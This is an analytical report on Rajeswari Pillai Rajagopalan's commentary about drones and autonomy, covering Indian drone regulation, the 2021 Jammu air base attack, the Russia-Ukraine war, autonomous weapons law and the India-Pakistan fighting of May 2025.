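# Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan on drones and autonomy in recent wars

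## What did Rajagopalan say about drones up to the Jammu attack of 2021?

Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan is an Indian security analyst who writes about Asian defence, nuclear weapons, outer space and military technology. She is a Resident Senior Fellow at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, but spent most of her career in New Delhi. Her ASPI speaker profile, *Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan*, lists a research post at the Institute of Defence Studies and Analyses and five years (2003 to 2007) in the government's National Security Council Secretariat. She then moved to the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), another think tank, where she directed the Centre for Security, Strategy and Technology. In 2018 and 2019 she was technical adviser to a United Nations expert group on preventing an arms race in outer space. She wrote a weekly column for The Diplomat,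 an online magazine on the Asia-Pacific, from 2018 to 2024, and has edited ORF volumes on future warfare. Her books are mostly about nuclear security, space policy and Asian military strategy. Drones are a small part of her work, and in 2018 she treated them mainly as a regulatory problem.

A drone is an aircraft with no one on board. A person flies it by remote control, it follows a programmed route, or onboard software flies it. Rajagopalan often uses the older term, unmanned aerial vehicle or UAV. *Fast-Tracking the Flight of India's Drone Industry* (Vats, 2022) quotes a similar definition from India's Drone Rules of 2021, which cover aircraft that operate autonomously or by remote control without a pilot on board. Many military drones fly home after a mission, but a loitering munition circles an area until it or its operator finds a target, then destroys itself by hitting the target.

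Autonomy is the degree to which a system navigates, finds targets or attacks without a human directing each step. A machine can be highly autonomous in navigation but have no autonomy in choosing targets. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human action. Rajpurohit's *Force Multipliers* (2026) adopts a similar definition from the US Defense Department. A drone swarm is a group of drones that share information and coordinate their movements. Carnegie Endowment (2017) tied swarms closely to autonomy because one operator directs the group, so the individual drones have to respond to each other by themselves.

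### The 2018 column

In March 2018, ORF published *Drones: Guidelines, regulations, and policy gaps in India*, a paper Rajagopalan wrote with Rahul Krishna. In May, The Diplomat published her column *Why India's Drone Policy Needs a Rethink*.

Rajagopalan began the column by noting that India had flown military drones for many years and was developing combat versions, but that civilian use remained underdeveloped because the government had not settled the rules. The military fleet was not large. Swaminathan (2015), in *Drones and India*, had put the number of drones India operated, military and other, at close to 50. India was also less active than it could have been in the international debate on governing drones, which she called a lost opportunity.

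She then described how widely drones had spread. Armed forces used them for reconnaissance, search and rescue, border patrol and combat, and she quoted Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, on how normal targeted killing by drone had become for the United States. Companies wanted them to deliver parcels and monitor ports and power plants. She cited a Goldman Sachs estimate of roughly $100 billion in worldwide spending on drones over five years. She argued that a government facing growth on this scale needed rules, which India had only in draft form.

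By Rajagopalan's account, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), India's civil aviation regulator, issued a public notice on civilian drones on 7 October 2014. Anyone who wanted to fly one needed approval from the DGCA, the air navigation authority, the defence establishment, the Ministry of Home Affairs and any other security agency concerned. She judged that this requirement amounted to a near complete ban. Carnegie Endowment (2016) described a ban on all civilian flights, under which a company could manufacture drones in India but not fly them there. Rajagopalan reported that the DGCA circulated draft guidelines in April 2016, with 21 days for public comment, and another set in October 2017, with comments due by the end of December. Neither set had become policy when she wrote, more than three and a half years after the first notice.

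Her main criticism, based on that record, was that the government had been slow to understand the implications of drones at home and abroad. She took the repeated drafts as a sign that many interested parties were pressing officials who had not yet grasped how quickly the industry was changing. She wrote that "blanket bans do not work," as people kept sighting drones in Indian skies despite the near-ban.

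The sightings show that enforcement was weak, but not that the ban had no effect, because she gave no figures and nobody knows how many drones would have flown without it. A number that appeared three years later fits her view better. Katoch (2021), a retired Indian general, cited an official blueprint, reported by the Press Trust of India, that put the number of unregulated drones and similar aircraft in the country at more than 600,000. When so many owners ignore a rule, the authorities have little idea who is flying what.

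As a replacement, she proposed a fuller set of rules that would assign liability when drones collide or interfere with each other, and would cover licensing and quality control. She noted in particular that the DGCA's circulars set no import standards, although India imported most of its drones, and that there was no outline of quality control for drones made in India either.

She wanted India to take an active part at the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets standards for civil flying. ICAO had been working on drones since 2007 and had so far produced circulars and manuals, which she regarded as stop-gaps. Global rules would affect Indian interests whether or not India helped to write them. She also thought ICAO should consult the few countries that already had their own ground rules. She wrote that it was anybody's guess whether the "glacial pace" of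 India's bureaucracy and its coordination problems would allow any of this.

Rajagopalan was a little too pessimistic about timing. The government announced civilian drone regulations in August 2018, three months after the column, and they took effect that December. Later policy was closer to her advice. Vats describes several measures from 2021 onwards, including liberalised rules and, in two areas where Rajagopalan had found gaps, a certification scheme and an import policy.

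The column's larger limitation is that it opened with warfare but made recommendations only for civil aviation. Rajagopalan did not discuss how India should protect an airfield from a drone whose operator ignores licensing rules. Others soon discussed this threat. ISAS (2019), a South Asia research institute in Singapore, warned that drones let terrorist groups attack from safe havens across a border without losing their own members.

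### The attack on Jammu

Early on 27 June 2021, drones dropped two explosive devices on the Indian Air Force station at Jammu. The station is in the union territory of Jammu and Kashmir, 12 to 14 kilometres from the border with Pakistan. *Drone Attack on AFS Jammu Takes Asymmetric Warfare in India* (2021) reproduces the Air Force's statement, which described two low-intensity explosions in the station's technical area. One caused minor damage to the roof of a building, the other went off in the open, and neither damaged any equipment. Sudha Ramachandran's *Drone Attacks on Military Installation Rattle India’s Security Establishment*, in The Diplomat, adds that two Air Force personnel had minor injuries and that this was the first drone strike on a vital military installation in India.

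Beyond this, the accounts differ. VIF, a New Delhi think tank, timed the explosions at 1:27 and 1:32 a.m. The Sunday Guardian put both between 1:27 and 1:30. It also gave details that the Air Force had not: charges of two kilograms, probably of the military explosive RDX, released from a height of 100 metres. Some reports said the drones crashed into the base with their explosives, but investigators had found no wreckage, which suggested to Ramachandran that the drones had dropped their explosives and flown away.

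Indian forces already knew about small drones on this border. Government figures recorded 167 sightings along the western front in 2019 and 77 in 2020, and some of those aircraft had carried weapons or narcotics. According to a minister cited by Carnegie Endowment (2023), security forces had found more than 125 kilograms of heroin on recovered drones, along with pistols, ammunition, detonators and explosives. The June 2021 attack was new because someone used the aircraft to bomb a base instead of supplying people on the ground.

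Rajagopalan did not write any of the three commentaries on the Jammu attack that ORF filed under drones that week, which were by Angad Singh, Sushant Sareen and Kabir Taneja. Rajagopalan (2022) does not mention the attack in her introduction to *Future Warfare and Technology*, a collection of essays that she edited, or in the essay on emerging technologies that she wrote for it with Samyak Rai Leekha and Pulkit Mohan.

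Two general remarks in these texts could apply to Jammu, though neither text names a culprit. In the introduction, Rajagopalan observed that problems of attribution and deniability make it harder for governments to settle on a response. In the essay, she and her co-authors warned that emerging technologies make surprise attacks more likely because defenders struggle to detect and counter them in time. But the essay was about the nuclear risk from states that might strike first or launch on warning for fear of a surprise attack, and neither remark should be read as her verdict on the air base attack.

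Sareen (2021), in *Drone Terror Attack on Jammu Airport*, reported something like a consensus among Indian security agencies that the attack could not have happened without the Pakistani army. Ramachandran was more careful, writing that suspicion pointed towards Pakistan and groups it backs but that investigators were still looking for the launch site. Taneja (2021), in *As crude drones change the nature of terror, India needs to prepare*, focused more on the precedent. He pointed to Hmeimim, the Russian air base in Syria, and noted that drones made of scrap and duct tape could damage parked aircraft worth millions of dollars.

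### Why small drones are hard to stop

A counter-drone system detects, identifies and stops hostile drones, either by jamming or deceiving their electronics (a soft kill) or by physically destroying them (a hard kill). India's Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), the government's military research agency, had built a system that could do both. According to Swarajya's *What we know about the Indian armed forces ability to deploy*, the system jams a drone's communications at about three kilometres and targets it with a laser at one and a half.

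Suppose a small drone flies straight from the border to the base at 15 metres a second, and the defenders detect it four kilometres out. Both figures are assumptions. Dividing the detection distance by the speed gives the time left before the drone arrives.

| Point on the flight | Distance from base | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| Drone crosses the border | 14 km | 15 min 33 s |
| System detects it | 4 km | 4 min 27 s |
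| Jamming begins | 3 km | 3 min 20 s |
| Laser comes within range | 1.5 km | 1 min 40 s |

The flight takes nearly 16 minutes, but the defenders detect nothing for the first 11. They then have 67 seconds to decide whether the object is a bird, a hobbyist's quadcopter or an armed drone before it comes within jamming range. If jamming fails, the laser crew has 100 seconds. A launch from inside India, which investigators had not ruled out, could remove the first 11 minutes.

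Even these figures may be too favourable to the defence, since they depend on the system detecting a small drone four kilometres away. Such a drone returns a weak radar echo and gives off little heat or sound. It also flies low and slowly, so radar has trouble distinguishing it from buildings, trees and birds. India Foundation, another New Delhi think tank, wrote that India's air defence network was still developing the ability to detect such targets, with the equipment in trials but not yet in the field.

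Jamming the radio link stops a drone that a person is steering, but it has much less effect on one following a programmed route. That drone does not need commands in flight, so the defender has to disrupt its satellite navigation as well. Such a drone is autonomous only in its navigation. It flies to coordinates someone has entered and does not choose its target, so it is not an autonomous weapon, but it is already harder to stop than a drone steered by radio. Jammers can also disrupt the equipment of the side that uses them. ThePrint reported that the Indian Army, which flies its own small surveillance drones, feared interference with their frequencies, and that the problem had come up in one set of trials.

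Procurement lagged behind the research. The DRDO had developed its counter-drone system in 2020, but the armed forces had not ordered it, according to Business Insider India's *India has limited options for weapons that can take down enemy drones* (2021). Janes' *India's DRDO develops system to counter micro and mini UAVs* reported that, a month after the attack, the junior defence minister, Ajay Bhatt, told parliament that the DRDO had already demonstrated the system to the forces. Upadhyay, in *Counter UAS Technologies for India*, judged that the Indian forces had very limited operational experience of either drones or defences against them. Rajagopalan had complained in 2018 about slow officials and poor coordination in civil drone regulation. Her complaint applies fairly well to the delay in ordering the DRDO's system, though she had not made it about air defence.

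### Angad Singh's argument

Two days after the attack ORF published Singh's *Drone attacks: Not just a tech problem*, which diagnoses the problem more fully than Rajagopalan's texts do. Singh thought the light damage was a matter of luck and that the next attacker might aim better. The drones had reached the technical area undetected, although it houses a station's aircraft and other operational equipment and is supposed to be its most secure part. He suspected that the limits of cheap guidance had kept them from hitting anything valuable. Satellite and inertial navigation drifts over even moderate distances, while a remote pilot has to cope with poor visibility and a weak radio link.

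Rajagopalan did not dismiss defensive equipment, but she doubted that buying it would solve the problem. The choice between soft and hard kill depends on the case. At Jammu she would have preferred a soft kill, because it might have helped investigators trace the drone's origin. Against many drones at once, or heavier payloads, she thought rapid destruction might be more appropriate. Both kinds of defence cost far more than the drones. She also blamed an older failure by Indian authorities, who had let civilian building run up to the edges of air bases. At Ambala, home to India's new Rafale fighters, multi-storey buildings overlook the runway. Such buildings give an attacker a place to watch from and add to the clutter that hides a small drone.

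Singh argued that it is better to know when an attacker "first picks up a soldering iron and a circuit board" than to detect a drone on its approach. He cited the fight against the Islamic State, where he thought intelligence had curtailed drone attacks faster than defensive nets had, and noted that Indian forces had routinely intercepted, or at least interrupted, drone deliveries of weapons from Pakistan.

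Rajagopalan and Singh both distrust single sweeping measures, in her case a blanket ban and in his a ring of jammers. She saw the state's weakness in the ministries that make the rules and wanted a better civil framework. Singh was dealing with people who would ignore any framework, and the Jammu attack supports his view on that point. India had introduced strict new drone rules on 12 March 2021, but, as India Foundation observed, they did not prevent the attack fifteen weeks later. Good registration could still help a little by making it easier to recognise lawful drones and question unusual ones.

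Singh's argument is weaker for bombing flights than for smuggling flights, which need someone on the Indian side to collect the load, whom the police can watch or arrest. Singh conceded that sales of drones and their parts are hard to monitor, and if the builders of the Jammu drones worked in Pakistan, Indian intelligence would have had to find a small workshop in another country. When intelligence fails to do that, the base has only its four and a half minutes to respond, and only if it has a system that can detect the drone. Basrur records that Indian forces were using specialised counter-drone systems by May 2025, when India's strikes on Pakistan, called Operation Sindoor, began four days of fighting in which both sides used drones.

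## What does she conclude from the Russia-Ukraine war about drones and autonomy?

Rajagopalan mentions drones mostly in passing in her contributions to three 2024 collections on war and military technology. Her broadest judgement about technology in Ukraine is that planning, training and the will to fight still matter more than satellites. She has written at greater length about autonomous weapons, but mainly about the legal dispute over them.

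### The three collections

Rajagopalan mentions drones twice in her paper on how Asian governments reacted to the invasion. She writes that Chinese drones had found their way to Russia although China was not supplying weapons, and that India was adding reconnaissance drones and light tanks to match Chinese forces on the border. The paper is one of six that she and Cortney Weinbaum edited for *Conference Proceedings on Asia-Pacific and Indian Military and Defense Consequences* (Bauer, Bommakanti and colleagues, 2024). The proceedings come from a Track II dialogue, an unofficial meeting of experts meant to inform governments. Researchers from ORF and RAND, an American research organisation, held it at ORF's office in New Delhi on 12 January 2024, with sponsorship from the US State Department. The participants discussed Russian arms exports, India's choice between importing weapons and building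 them, and the war's effect on Asian security.

The second collection is *Future Warfare and Critical Technologies* (Rajagopalan and Patil, 2024), a guide to how new technologies might change war. ORF and the journal Global Policy published its 13 essays in February 2024. Rajagopalan wrote a chapter on China's nuclear forces and co-wrote the introduction with her ORF colleague Sameer Patil. Zachary Kallenborn wrote the chapter on drone swarms, so its arguments are his rather than Rajagopalan's.

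She comes closest to judging drones in a chapter on satellites for a third collection, *The Military Lessons of the Russia-Ukraine War* (Bommakanti, 2024). She also wrote about the war's consequences in The Diplomat. Bauer and colleagues cite her column of 5 January 2024, "India's Russia Defense Gambit", to support the view that further disruption to Russian arms supplies could push India to buy elsewhere and build more at home.

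### Her argument about technology in the war

In the satellite chapter, Rajagopalan describes drones being used for surveillance and for strikes far behind the front. Both sides used them so widely that she finds it hard to tell how much of the surveillance came from space. She also mentions Ukrainian drone attacks on Moscow, which Russia appeared to be countering by jamming GPS, the American satellite navigation system, to drown out the signals that receivers pick up. Russia used the same method against Ukraine's GPS-guided rockets, which had at first done heavy damage to Russian forces. She adds that Russia did not have jammers everywhere and that Ukraine seemed to have found ways around them.

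She thinks the larger change is in who can use space. Satellite services have become cheaper, and private companies now supply many of them. Volunteers raised the money for Ukraine's access to a Finnish company's radar satellite. Starlink, a private network of more than 5,000 small satellites, replaced the communications that Russia had disabled early in the war. But its operator then refrained from helping Ukraine attack targets behind the front, including in Crimea. She thinks this constrained Ukrainian operations and showed how much armies now rely on companies that do not necessarily answer to any state.

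She thought the overall shape of the war still depended on "more traditional factors, including relative military power, planning, training, and will power." Satellites could help, but they were unlikely to decide who won. She argued that they show where forces are but reveal little about how well those forces will fight. Russia had excellent satellites in February 2022, but its invasion failed because its planning was poor and the Ukrainians were determined. Ukraine's counteroffensive failed in the summer of 2023 even though its allies were supplying it with satellite intelligence.

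She did not apply this verdict to drones herself, so extending it to them is an inference. The inference is reasonable for surveillance drones, which have the same limitation as satellites, but weaker for attack drones, which destroy targets as well as find them.

The lessons she drew for Asia, in her paper for Bauer and colleagues, hardly involve drones. She argued that prewar estimates of military strength can be badly wrong, because poorly equipped but determined troops can hold out on their own soil. She expected this to make China recalculate what an invasion of Taiwan would require. The training Western countries gave Ukraine after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 also proved valuable, which is a reason to train Taiwan's forces before any invasion. She also thought Beijing would have noticed how long Western governments stayed united. For India, the main consequence was trouble getting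 Russian equipment and spare parts. India had already intensified its preparations for a possible conflict with China before the war, and she thought the war had added to them.

### Drone numbers and effects since she wrote

More recent figures suggest that drones play a larger part in the war than her chapter describes. Satyavir and Sharma (2025) collect several in *Drone Warfare in Russia-Ukraine Conflict*. In May 2023 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. On 31 May 2025, Ukraine's deputy defence minister, Oleksandr Kozenko, told a security conference in Singapore that his country produced 10 million drones a year and that drones now carried out 80 per cent of battlefield attacks. The 10 million figure may describe capacity rather than actual production, since the newspaper that Satyavir and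 Sharma cite for it reported that Ukraine *can* make that many.

RUSI's own estimate is lower than the minister's and probably more reliable. In a study from mid-2024 to February 2025, RUSI attributed 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian systems to drones.

The same study found that most attacks with small drones fail. Many of these are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using live video from the drone's camera. Between 60 and 80 per cent of them failed to reach their targets because of jamming, weather or enemy fire. An army that wants three to reach a tank must launch about eight at the lower failure rate and 15 at the higher one. It can sustain this only if the drones are cheap and factories can replace them quickly.

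Satyavir and Sharma also found that drones had mostly made older weapons more effective instead of replacing them. Drones spot targets for artillery, guide missiles fired from helicopters and warn tank crews about anti-tank teams. Citing RUSI again, Satyavir and Sharma report that the greatest threat to Ukrainian troops over a recent six-month period was the glide bomb, a Soviet-era bomb with added wings and satellite guidance that Russian aircraft release from a safe distance.

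Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web supports her emphasis on planning. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine used small commercial drones to attack Russia's strategic bombers at their bases. Gateway House, a Mumbai think tank, noted that the operation took more than a year to prepare and that the Ukrainians first had to get the drones close to their targets.

Her conclusion about what decides the war still holds up fairly well, because by mid-2025 both sides were using drones on an enormous scale and the front had barely moved. Her distinction between technology and traditional factors holds up less well, because a country that can replace thousands of drones a week has more military power than one that cannot, and training an army now includes training drone pilots.

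### Why jamming encourages autonomy

Rajagopalan described the contest between jammers and guided weapons but did not discuss what it implies for autonomy. Armies in Ukraine have had to consider this, because the effect of jamming depends on which decisions a person still makes while the weapon is in flight.

| Type of drone | Who chooses the target | Who steers the final approach | Effect of cutting the radio link near the target |
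|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | A person | A person | The pilot loses control and the drone usually misses |
| Self-steering drone | A person | Software | Little, once a person has set the target |
| Autonomous weapon | Software | Software | Little |

Some self-steering drones fly to preset coordinates, while others use a camera to follow an object that the operator has marked on a screen. An autonomous weapon selects a target itself by comparing what its sensors detect with the kinds of object it has been trained to recognise.

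A jammer on the target interferes more with the pilot's signal as the drone approaches. Suppose the pilot is five kilometres from a tank that carries a jammer as powerful as the pilot's transmitter. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so the drone receives both signals equally strongly halfway to the tank. At 500 metres from the tank, the drone is nine times as far from the pilot as from the jammer, so the jammer's signal is 81 times stronger. At 100 metres, it is about 2,400 times stronger. Operators can avoid some of the jamming by switching frequencies, but the pilot's signal is still weakest relative to the jamming when the drone needs precise steering.

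One answer to jamming is to replace the radio link with a cable. Russia was the first to field drones that unwind an optical fibre behind them, which keeps the pilot in control and leaves no radio signal to jam, although the fibre can snag when the drone flies low. The other answer is to let software steer the drone over the last stretch to its target. Neither requires software to choose the target. Letting software choose becomes attractive when the drone loses contact before anyone has seen a target, for example when it is hunting vehicles far behind the front, because the alternative is a wasted flight.

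Large numbers of drones create similar pressure, because no person could keep up with a swarm of thousands, as Kallenborn argued in his chapter for Rajagopalan and Patil.

### How much autonomy there is in Ukraine

Ukraine may already have moved from the second row of the table to the third. Shimona Mohan, another contributor to Bommakanti's collection, reported that Ukraine's military approved the Saker Scout in October 2023. This drone can find, identify and attack 64 types of Russian military object, even without communications. Mohan thought Ukraine might be the first country confirmed to use drones that can kill without a human operator in the loop, but the approval does not show how often soldiers use the drone in that way.

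Satyavir and Sharma called the autonomy they found by mid-2025 rudimentary. In May, Russia had begun series production of the Tyuvik, an attack drone that uses neural networks to navigate and recognise targets. Russia could also send out groups of two to six drones with limited ability to coordinate. Ukraine had tested a carrier drone that releases smaller attack drones about 300 kilometres away. Both sides navigated with cameras and stored terrain data where GPS did not work.

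According to the two authors, fully autonomous swarms had not yet fought. Such a swarm has to exchange large amounts of data at high speed, which makes it vulnerable to jamming. Better sensors and processors also raise the price of each drone until it costs about as much as a cruise missile, and an army can't afford to lose most of its drones at that price. This is a serious obstacle in a war where most small drones never reach their targets.

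Kallenborn had dated the first use of a swarm in combat to May 2021, when Israel used one to locate Hamas militants for later attacks. The two accounts are compatible, because his definition requires only that the drones coordinate, and those drones were collecting information. Kumar (2026), an Indian infantry colonel, went further than Satyavir and Sharma by listing both autonomous navigation and autonomous strikes among the key trends in Ukraine's use of drones. There is good evidence that software increasingly steers the drones, but much weaker evidence that it regularly chooses the targets. That judgement dates from mid-2025 and may not hold for long, because a drone model in this war stays useful for only a few weeks.

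### Human control, rules and escalation

Rajagopalan discusses autonomous weapons most fully in the 2022 essay on emerging technologies, where she and her co-authors set out three legal objections. An autonomous weapon may fail to distinguish civilians from combatants, and it may fail to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the value of a military target. States may also be unable to carry out the review that international law requires to check that a new weapon can be used lawfully.

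On the other hand, they wrote, these weapons could put fewer soldiers at risk, and a machine without emotions might do less accidental harm. Some supporters think it is too early to judge the weapons' legality, because armed forces could use them where there are few civilians, such as at sea. This is a good argument against a complete ban, but it does not apply much to Ukraine, where the fighting runs through towns and villages.

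Kallenborn warned that if one drone in a swarm mistakes a school bus for a tank and attacks it, the others may follow. A human pilot who makes the same mistake normally sends only one drone, so this danger makes the first legal objection more serious.

The 2022 essay describes a deadlock over rules for autonomous weapons. A UN group of government experts had discussed the weapons since 2017 and adopted guiding principles in 2019, which critics found vague. Some states wanted a binding treaty, others opposed one, and both camps criticised the compromises. Rajagopalan and her co-authors blamed the deadlock on geopolitical competition. They proposed starting with political agreements on emerging technologies in general, including agreements to exchange information and set up hotlines between military operations offices.

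These measures are realistic because governments can adopt them without first agreeing on a treaty. A hotline might stop an accident from turning into a larger clash. But it would not settle whether software may choose whom to attack, and a treaty on that question would be hard to verify. A software update could turn a self-steering drone into an autonomous weapon, and an inspector could not tell the difference by looking at it. The essay concedes that emerging technologies make traditional arms inspections harder.

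In their 2024 introduction, Rajagopalan and Patil noted growing calls for a global ban on such technologies and said that several countries were trying to deploy them as quickly as possible. They did not say whether they supported a ban. They expressed concern most clearly when summarizing an essay by Laura Bruun, who warned that relying on AI could make it harder to tell a genuine accident from a violation of the laws of war. They called this "a precautionary tale for applying all critical technologies in warfighting." Rajagopalan does not specify in either text how much control a person should keep over an attack.

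She also says little about whether drones themselves make escalation more likely. In the 2022 essay, she and her co-authors worried instead that states with small nuclear arsenals might enlarge them. Bishnoi and Bakshi (2026), in *Emerging Threat Vectors*, treat autonomy itself as a cause of escalation problems, because it leaves less time for decisions and makes it harder to tell who was responsible for an attack.

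Another risk follows from her observation about Starlink. Ukraine guides its explosive uncrewed boats through Starlink terminals and finds their targets with commercial satellite images. Satyavir and Sharma argue that this makes the satellites legitimate military targets for Russia, which can destroy satellites.

### Whether the present role of drones will last

Satyavir and Sharma think it may be too early to judge whether the way armies now use drones is permanent or "a transitory phase born out of a specific context." Russia and Ukraine have been fighting a war of attrition along mostly static lines with limited means, and cheap drones suit that kind of war. Ukraine also needed weapons it could make itself because its supply of Western ones was uncertain. In a large war between similar powers seeking a decisive result, they expect heavy firepower and mass manoeuvre to matter most, with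 drones in support.

The early part of the war gives some reason for caution. In the first months, Ukraine's Turkish-made Bayraktar TB2, a large armed drone, destroyed Russian tanks and supply columns. By the end of 2022, Russian jamming and air defences had driven it out of the battle. A columnist in ThePrint concluded that any sudden advantage from military technology is temporary, and saw drones as one more part of combined arms, the coordinated use of different kinds of force.

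After the TB2 failed, both armies switched to smaller and cheaper drones. *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that future conflicts will increasingly resemble this "high-tech cat-and-mouse game." The Carnegie Endowment argued in December 2025 that the patterns seen in Ukraine were not an anomaly and that their effects reached from Myanmar to the South China Sea.

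Drones also help keep the front static, which makes it hard to treat the static front as a special circumstance that happens to favour them. RUSI found that any movement outside concealed positions drew an immediate response from drones waiting overhead. An army that planned a war of rapid movement could run into the same difficulty. Satyavir and Sharma themselves conclude that drones are now an integral part of armed forces, so their doubt seems to be about how dominant drones will remain.

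How much of this applies in Asia depends on the location. Rajagopalan is most concerned about a clash on the India-China border and a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. By her count, more than 100,000 troops face each other on the border. Surveillance drones are useful during such long deployments, but thin mountain air reduces lift and cold drains batteries. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, while a typical small attack drone in Ukraine flies 25 kilometres or less. Such drones could not cross from the mainland unless a ship or larger aircraft carried them, but Taiwan's defenders could launch them from the beaches.

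## What does she think India should do, and how does the advice look since 2025?

Rajagopalan gave India explicit advice on drones in her May 2018 column in The Diplomat. Two later texts are less directly relevant. In the 2022 essay on emerging technologies, she and her co-authors proposed agreements for governments in general. In her 2024 paper on Asian reactions to the Ukraine war, she explained why India was trying to depend less on Russian weapons.

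She does not say in any of these how India should defend an air base, which military drones it should buy or how it should organise the units that fly them. She did not address air base defence after the Jammu attack either. The Diplomat lists five columns by her from July 2021, on border roads, China's ties with Pakistan, a meeting of foreign ministers, a Russian hypersonic missile and an American visit. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, a disarmament group, lists about 70 of her articles and talks from June 2022 to November 2024. Only one title mentions drones, and it concerns security at the 2023 G20 summit in India. Angad Singh, not Rajagopalan, wrote the practical advice that ORF published after Jammu, including the preference for jamming the drones and the criticism of tall buildings beside air bases.

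### Civil rules and imported parts

The main objection to the civil rules she proposed in 2018 is that attackers would ignore them. She did not answer this objection, but she was writing about civil flying and had not suggested that licences would prevent attacks.

The government had adopted most of this advice well before Operation Sindoor. It issued regulations in 2018, a policy roadmap in 2019, draft rules in June 2020 and liberalised rules in 2021. Gateway House notes that the 2020 draft introduced drone ports, which are designated areas for take-off and landing.

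Her point about missing import standards has gained military importance. The worry now is that a drone assembled in India may contain Chinese parts, which China could stop selling during a crisis. Since 2023 India has barred the makers of its military drones from using Chinese components. Enforcing that ban takes more than a standard for imported drones, because officials have to trace the motors, batteries and circuit boards inside Indian drones to their makers. Chinese factories dominate the supply of small-drone parts, so an Indian firm that avoids them is likely to pay more and wait longer. Her column, written five years before the ban, does not discuss that trade-off.

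### Building weapons at home

Rajagopalan comes closest to giving advice on military supply in her paper for Bauer and colleagues. She estimated that around 80 per cent of India's defence inventory was still Soviet or Russian after two decades of trying to diversify. The Indian Air Force had told a parliamentary committee that a major Russian delivery due in 2023 would not arrive, and she thought the delay might affect the S-400 air defence system. The air force had also cut its projected spending on modernisation from 853 billion rupees to 588 billion, a fall of nearly a third.

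Rajagopalan expected India's "over-dependence" on Russian weapons to speed up both production at home and purchases from other countries. One example was the navy's interest in French Rafale fighters to replace Russian MiG-29s on its aircraft carriers.

This is more a forecast than a recommendation, though she seems to approve of the direction. It concerns fighters, missiles and spare parts. Extending it to drones is reasonable, because an army that expects to lose hundreds of them needs factories it can rely on, but she did not make that argument.

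Derek Grossman and Melissa Shostak of RAND give reasons for doubt in another chapter of the same proceedings. India had aimed to make 70 per cent of its defence equipment at home but was making only 30 per cent. It had done better with components, bringing 2,500 of 4,666 listed items into domestic production. They attributed the shortfall partly to bureaucratic inefficiency. Rajagopalan does not answer this objection in her paper, but she would probably accept much of it, since she complained about the same bureaucracy in 2018. Small drones should be easier for Indian industry to make than fighter jets, because they need no jet engine and a firm can test and change a design within weeks.

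### Agreements with other governments

In 2018 she advised India to take an active part in drone talks at ICAO, the UN civil aviation agency. That advice has little bearing on war, because the treaty that governs ICAO's work applies only to civil aircraft. ICAO rules would not have covered the drones that India and Pakistan sent against each other.

The 2022 essay's proposal for hotlines between military operations offices is more relevant. India and Pakistan already had such a line. It did not prevent the fighting of May 2025, but the two armies used it to arrange the ceasefire. India's foreign secretary announced on 10 May that Pakistan's head of military operations had telephoned his Indian counterpart that afternoon and they had agreed to stop firing at five o'clock. The United States claimed credit for the ceasefire, so it is hard to say how much the hotline contributed beyond settling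 the time.

On autonomous weapons, the essay's preference for starting with political agreements is close to India's official position. Pradhan (2025), in *India and the Global LAWS Debates* (LAWS are lethal autonomous weapon systems), describes India as favouring flexible, voluntary commitments to human accountability and the laws of war. But a government can abandon a voluntary commitment as soon as it becomes inconvenient. The deadlock over a treaty is a good reason to start with a weaker agreement, but that agreement might not hold in a war.

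### The fighting of May 2025

On 25 November 2025, Rajagopalan discussed the lessons of the fighting with Elizabeth Threlkeld, who directs the South Asia programme at the Stimson Center, an American think tank. The published outline of the conversation, Stimson Center's *Rajeswari Rajagopalan* (2025), has headings on escalation, information warfare, nuclear theory and crisis management. It has no heading on drones, although they may have come up in the section on China and emerging technologies, which lasted under four minutes. The outline lists topics but not her conclusions, so it doesn't show whether the fighting changed her views.

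India began Operation Sindoor on 7 May in response to a terrorist attack at Pahalgam in Kashmir. According to Basrur's *The Use of Drones Marks a New Phase in India-Pakistan Hostilities* (2025), India struck nine sites in Pakistan with missiles and used loitering munitions to make the attack more effective.

India and Pakistan both used imported and home-made drones. India sent Israeli-made Harop loitering munitions into Pakistan on 8 May, according to *India’s ‘Israeli drone’ gamble* (2025), a report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. India also used its own loitering munitions. *The Drone Frontier* (2026), from CENJOWS, a think tank linked to the Indian armed forces, considers these proven in combat. Pakistan's drones ranged from basic models to two Turkish types, the YIHA loitering munition and the armed Songar, according to The Week's *Evolution of India’s defence* (2026).

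The two governments disagree about who launched what and when. Usman Haider, an analyst who studied at the National Defence University in Islamabad, set out their claims in *Drones, Long-Range Anti-radiation Missiles, and the Next Indo-Pakistan Crisis*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs.

| Date in May 2025 | India's account | Pakistan's account |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | India attacked Pakistani radars with drones, in reply to an earlier Pakistani attack | It stopped all the drones except one, which did minor damage to an air defence system in Lahore |
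| Night of 8–9 May | Pakistan sent 300 to 400 drones against 36 locations | It had launched no drones |
| 9 May | India sent a second wave, in reply to the Pakistani drones | It had intercepted another 48 Indian drones by midday |
| 10 May | The army published pictures of Pakistani drone debris | It intercepted every drone in a third Indian wave and sent its own drones against military targets |

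Haider found it difficult to establish whether Pakistan launched any drones before 10 May, the first day on which both governments agree that it did. He also could not confirm India's claim that it destroyed radars at Chunian, Arifwala and Pasrur, because no commercially available satellite image shows the damage. The interception figures are just as uncertain, because a downed drone may have been hit by a shell, jammed, developed a fault or run out of fuel, and neither side has published enough to show which.

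India's figure works out at eight to eleven drones per location. In his chapter for Rajagopalan and Patil, Kallenborn cites a 2012 master's thesis from the US Naval Postgraduate School which found that eight drones could overwhelm a destroyer, with four typically hitting the ship. India reported damage on nothing close to that scale. Many of the drones may have been unarmed and sent to expose Indian radars, or they may have arrived one at a time. The count may also be too high. The total is not enough to judge either the attack or the defence without knowing what the drones carried and when they arrived.

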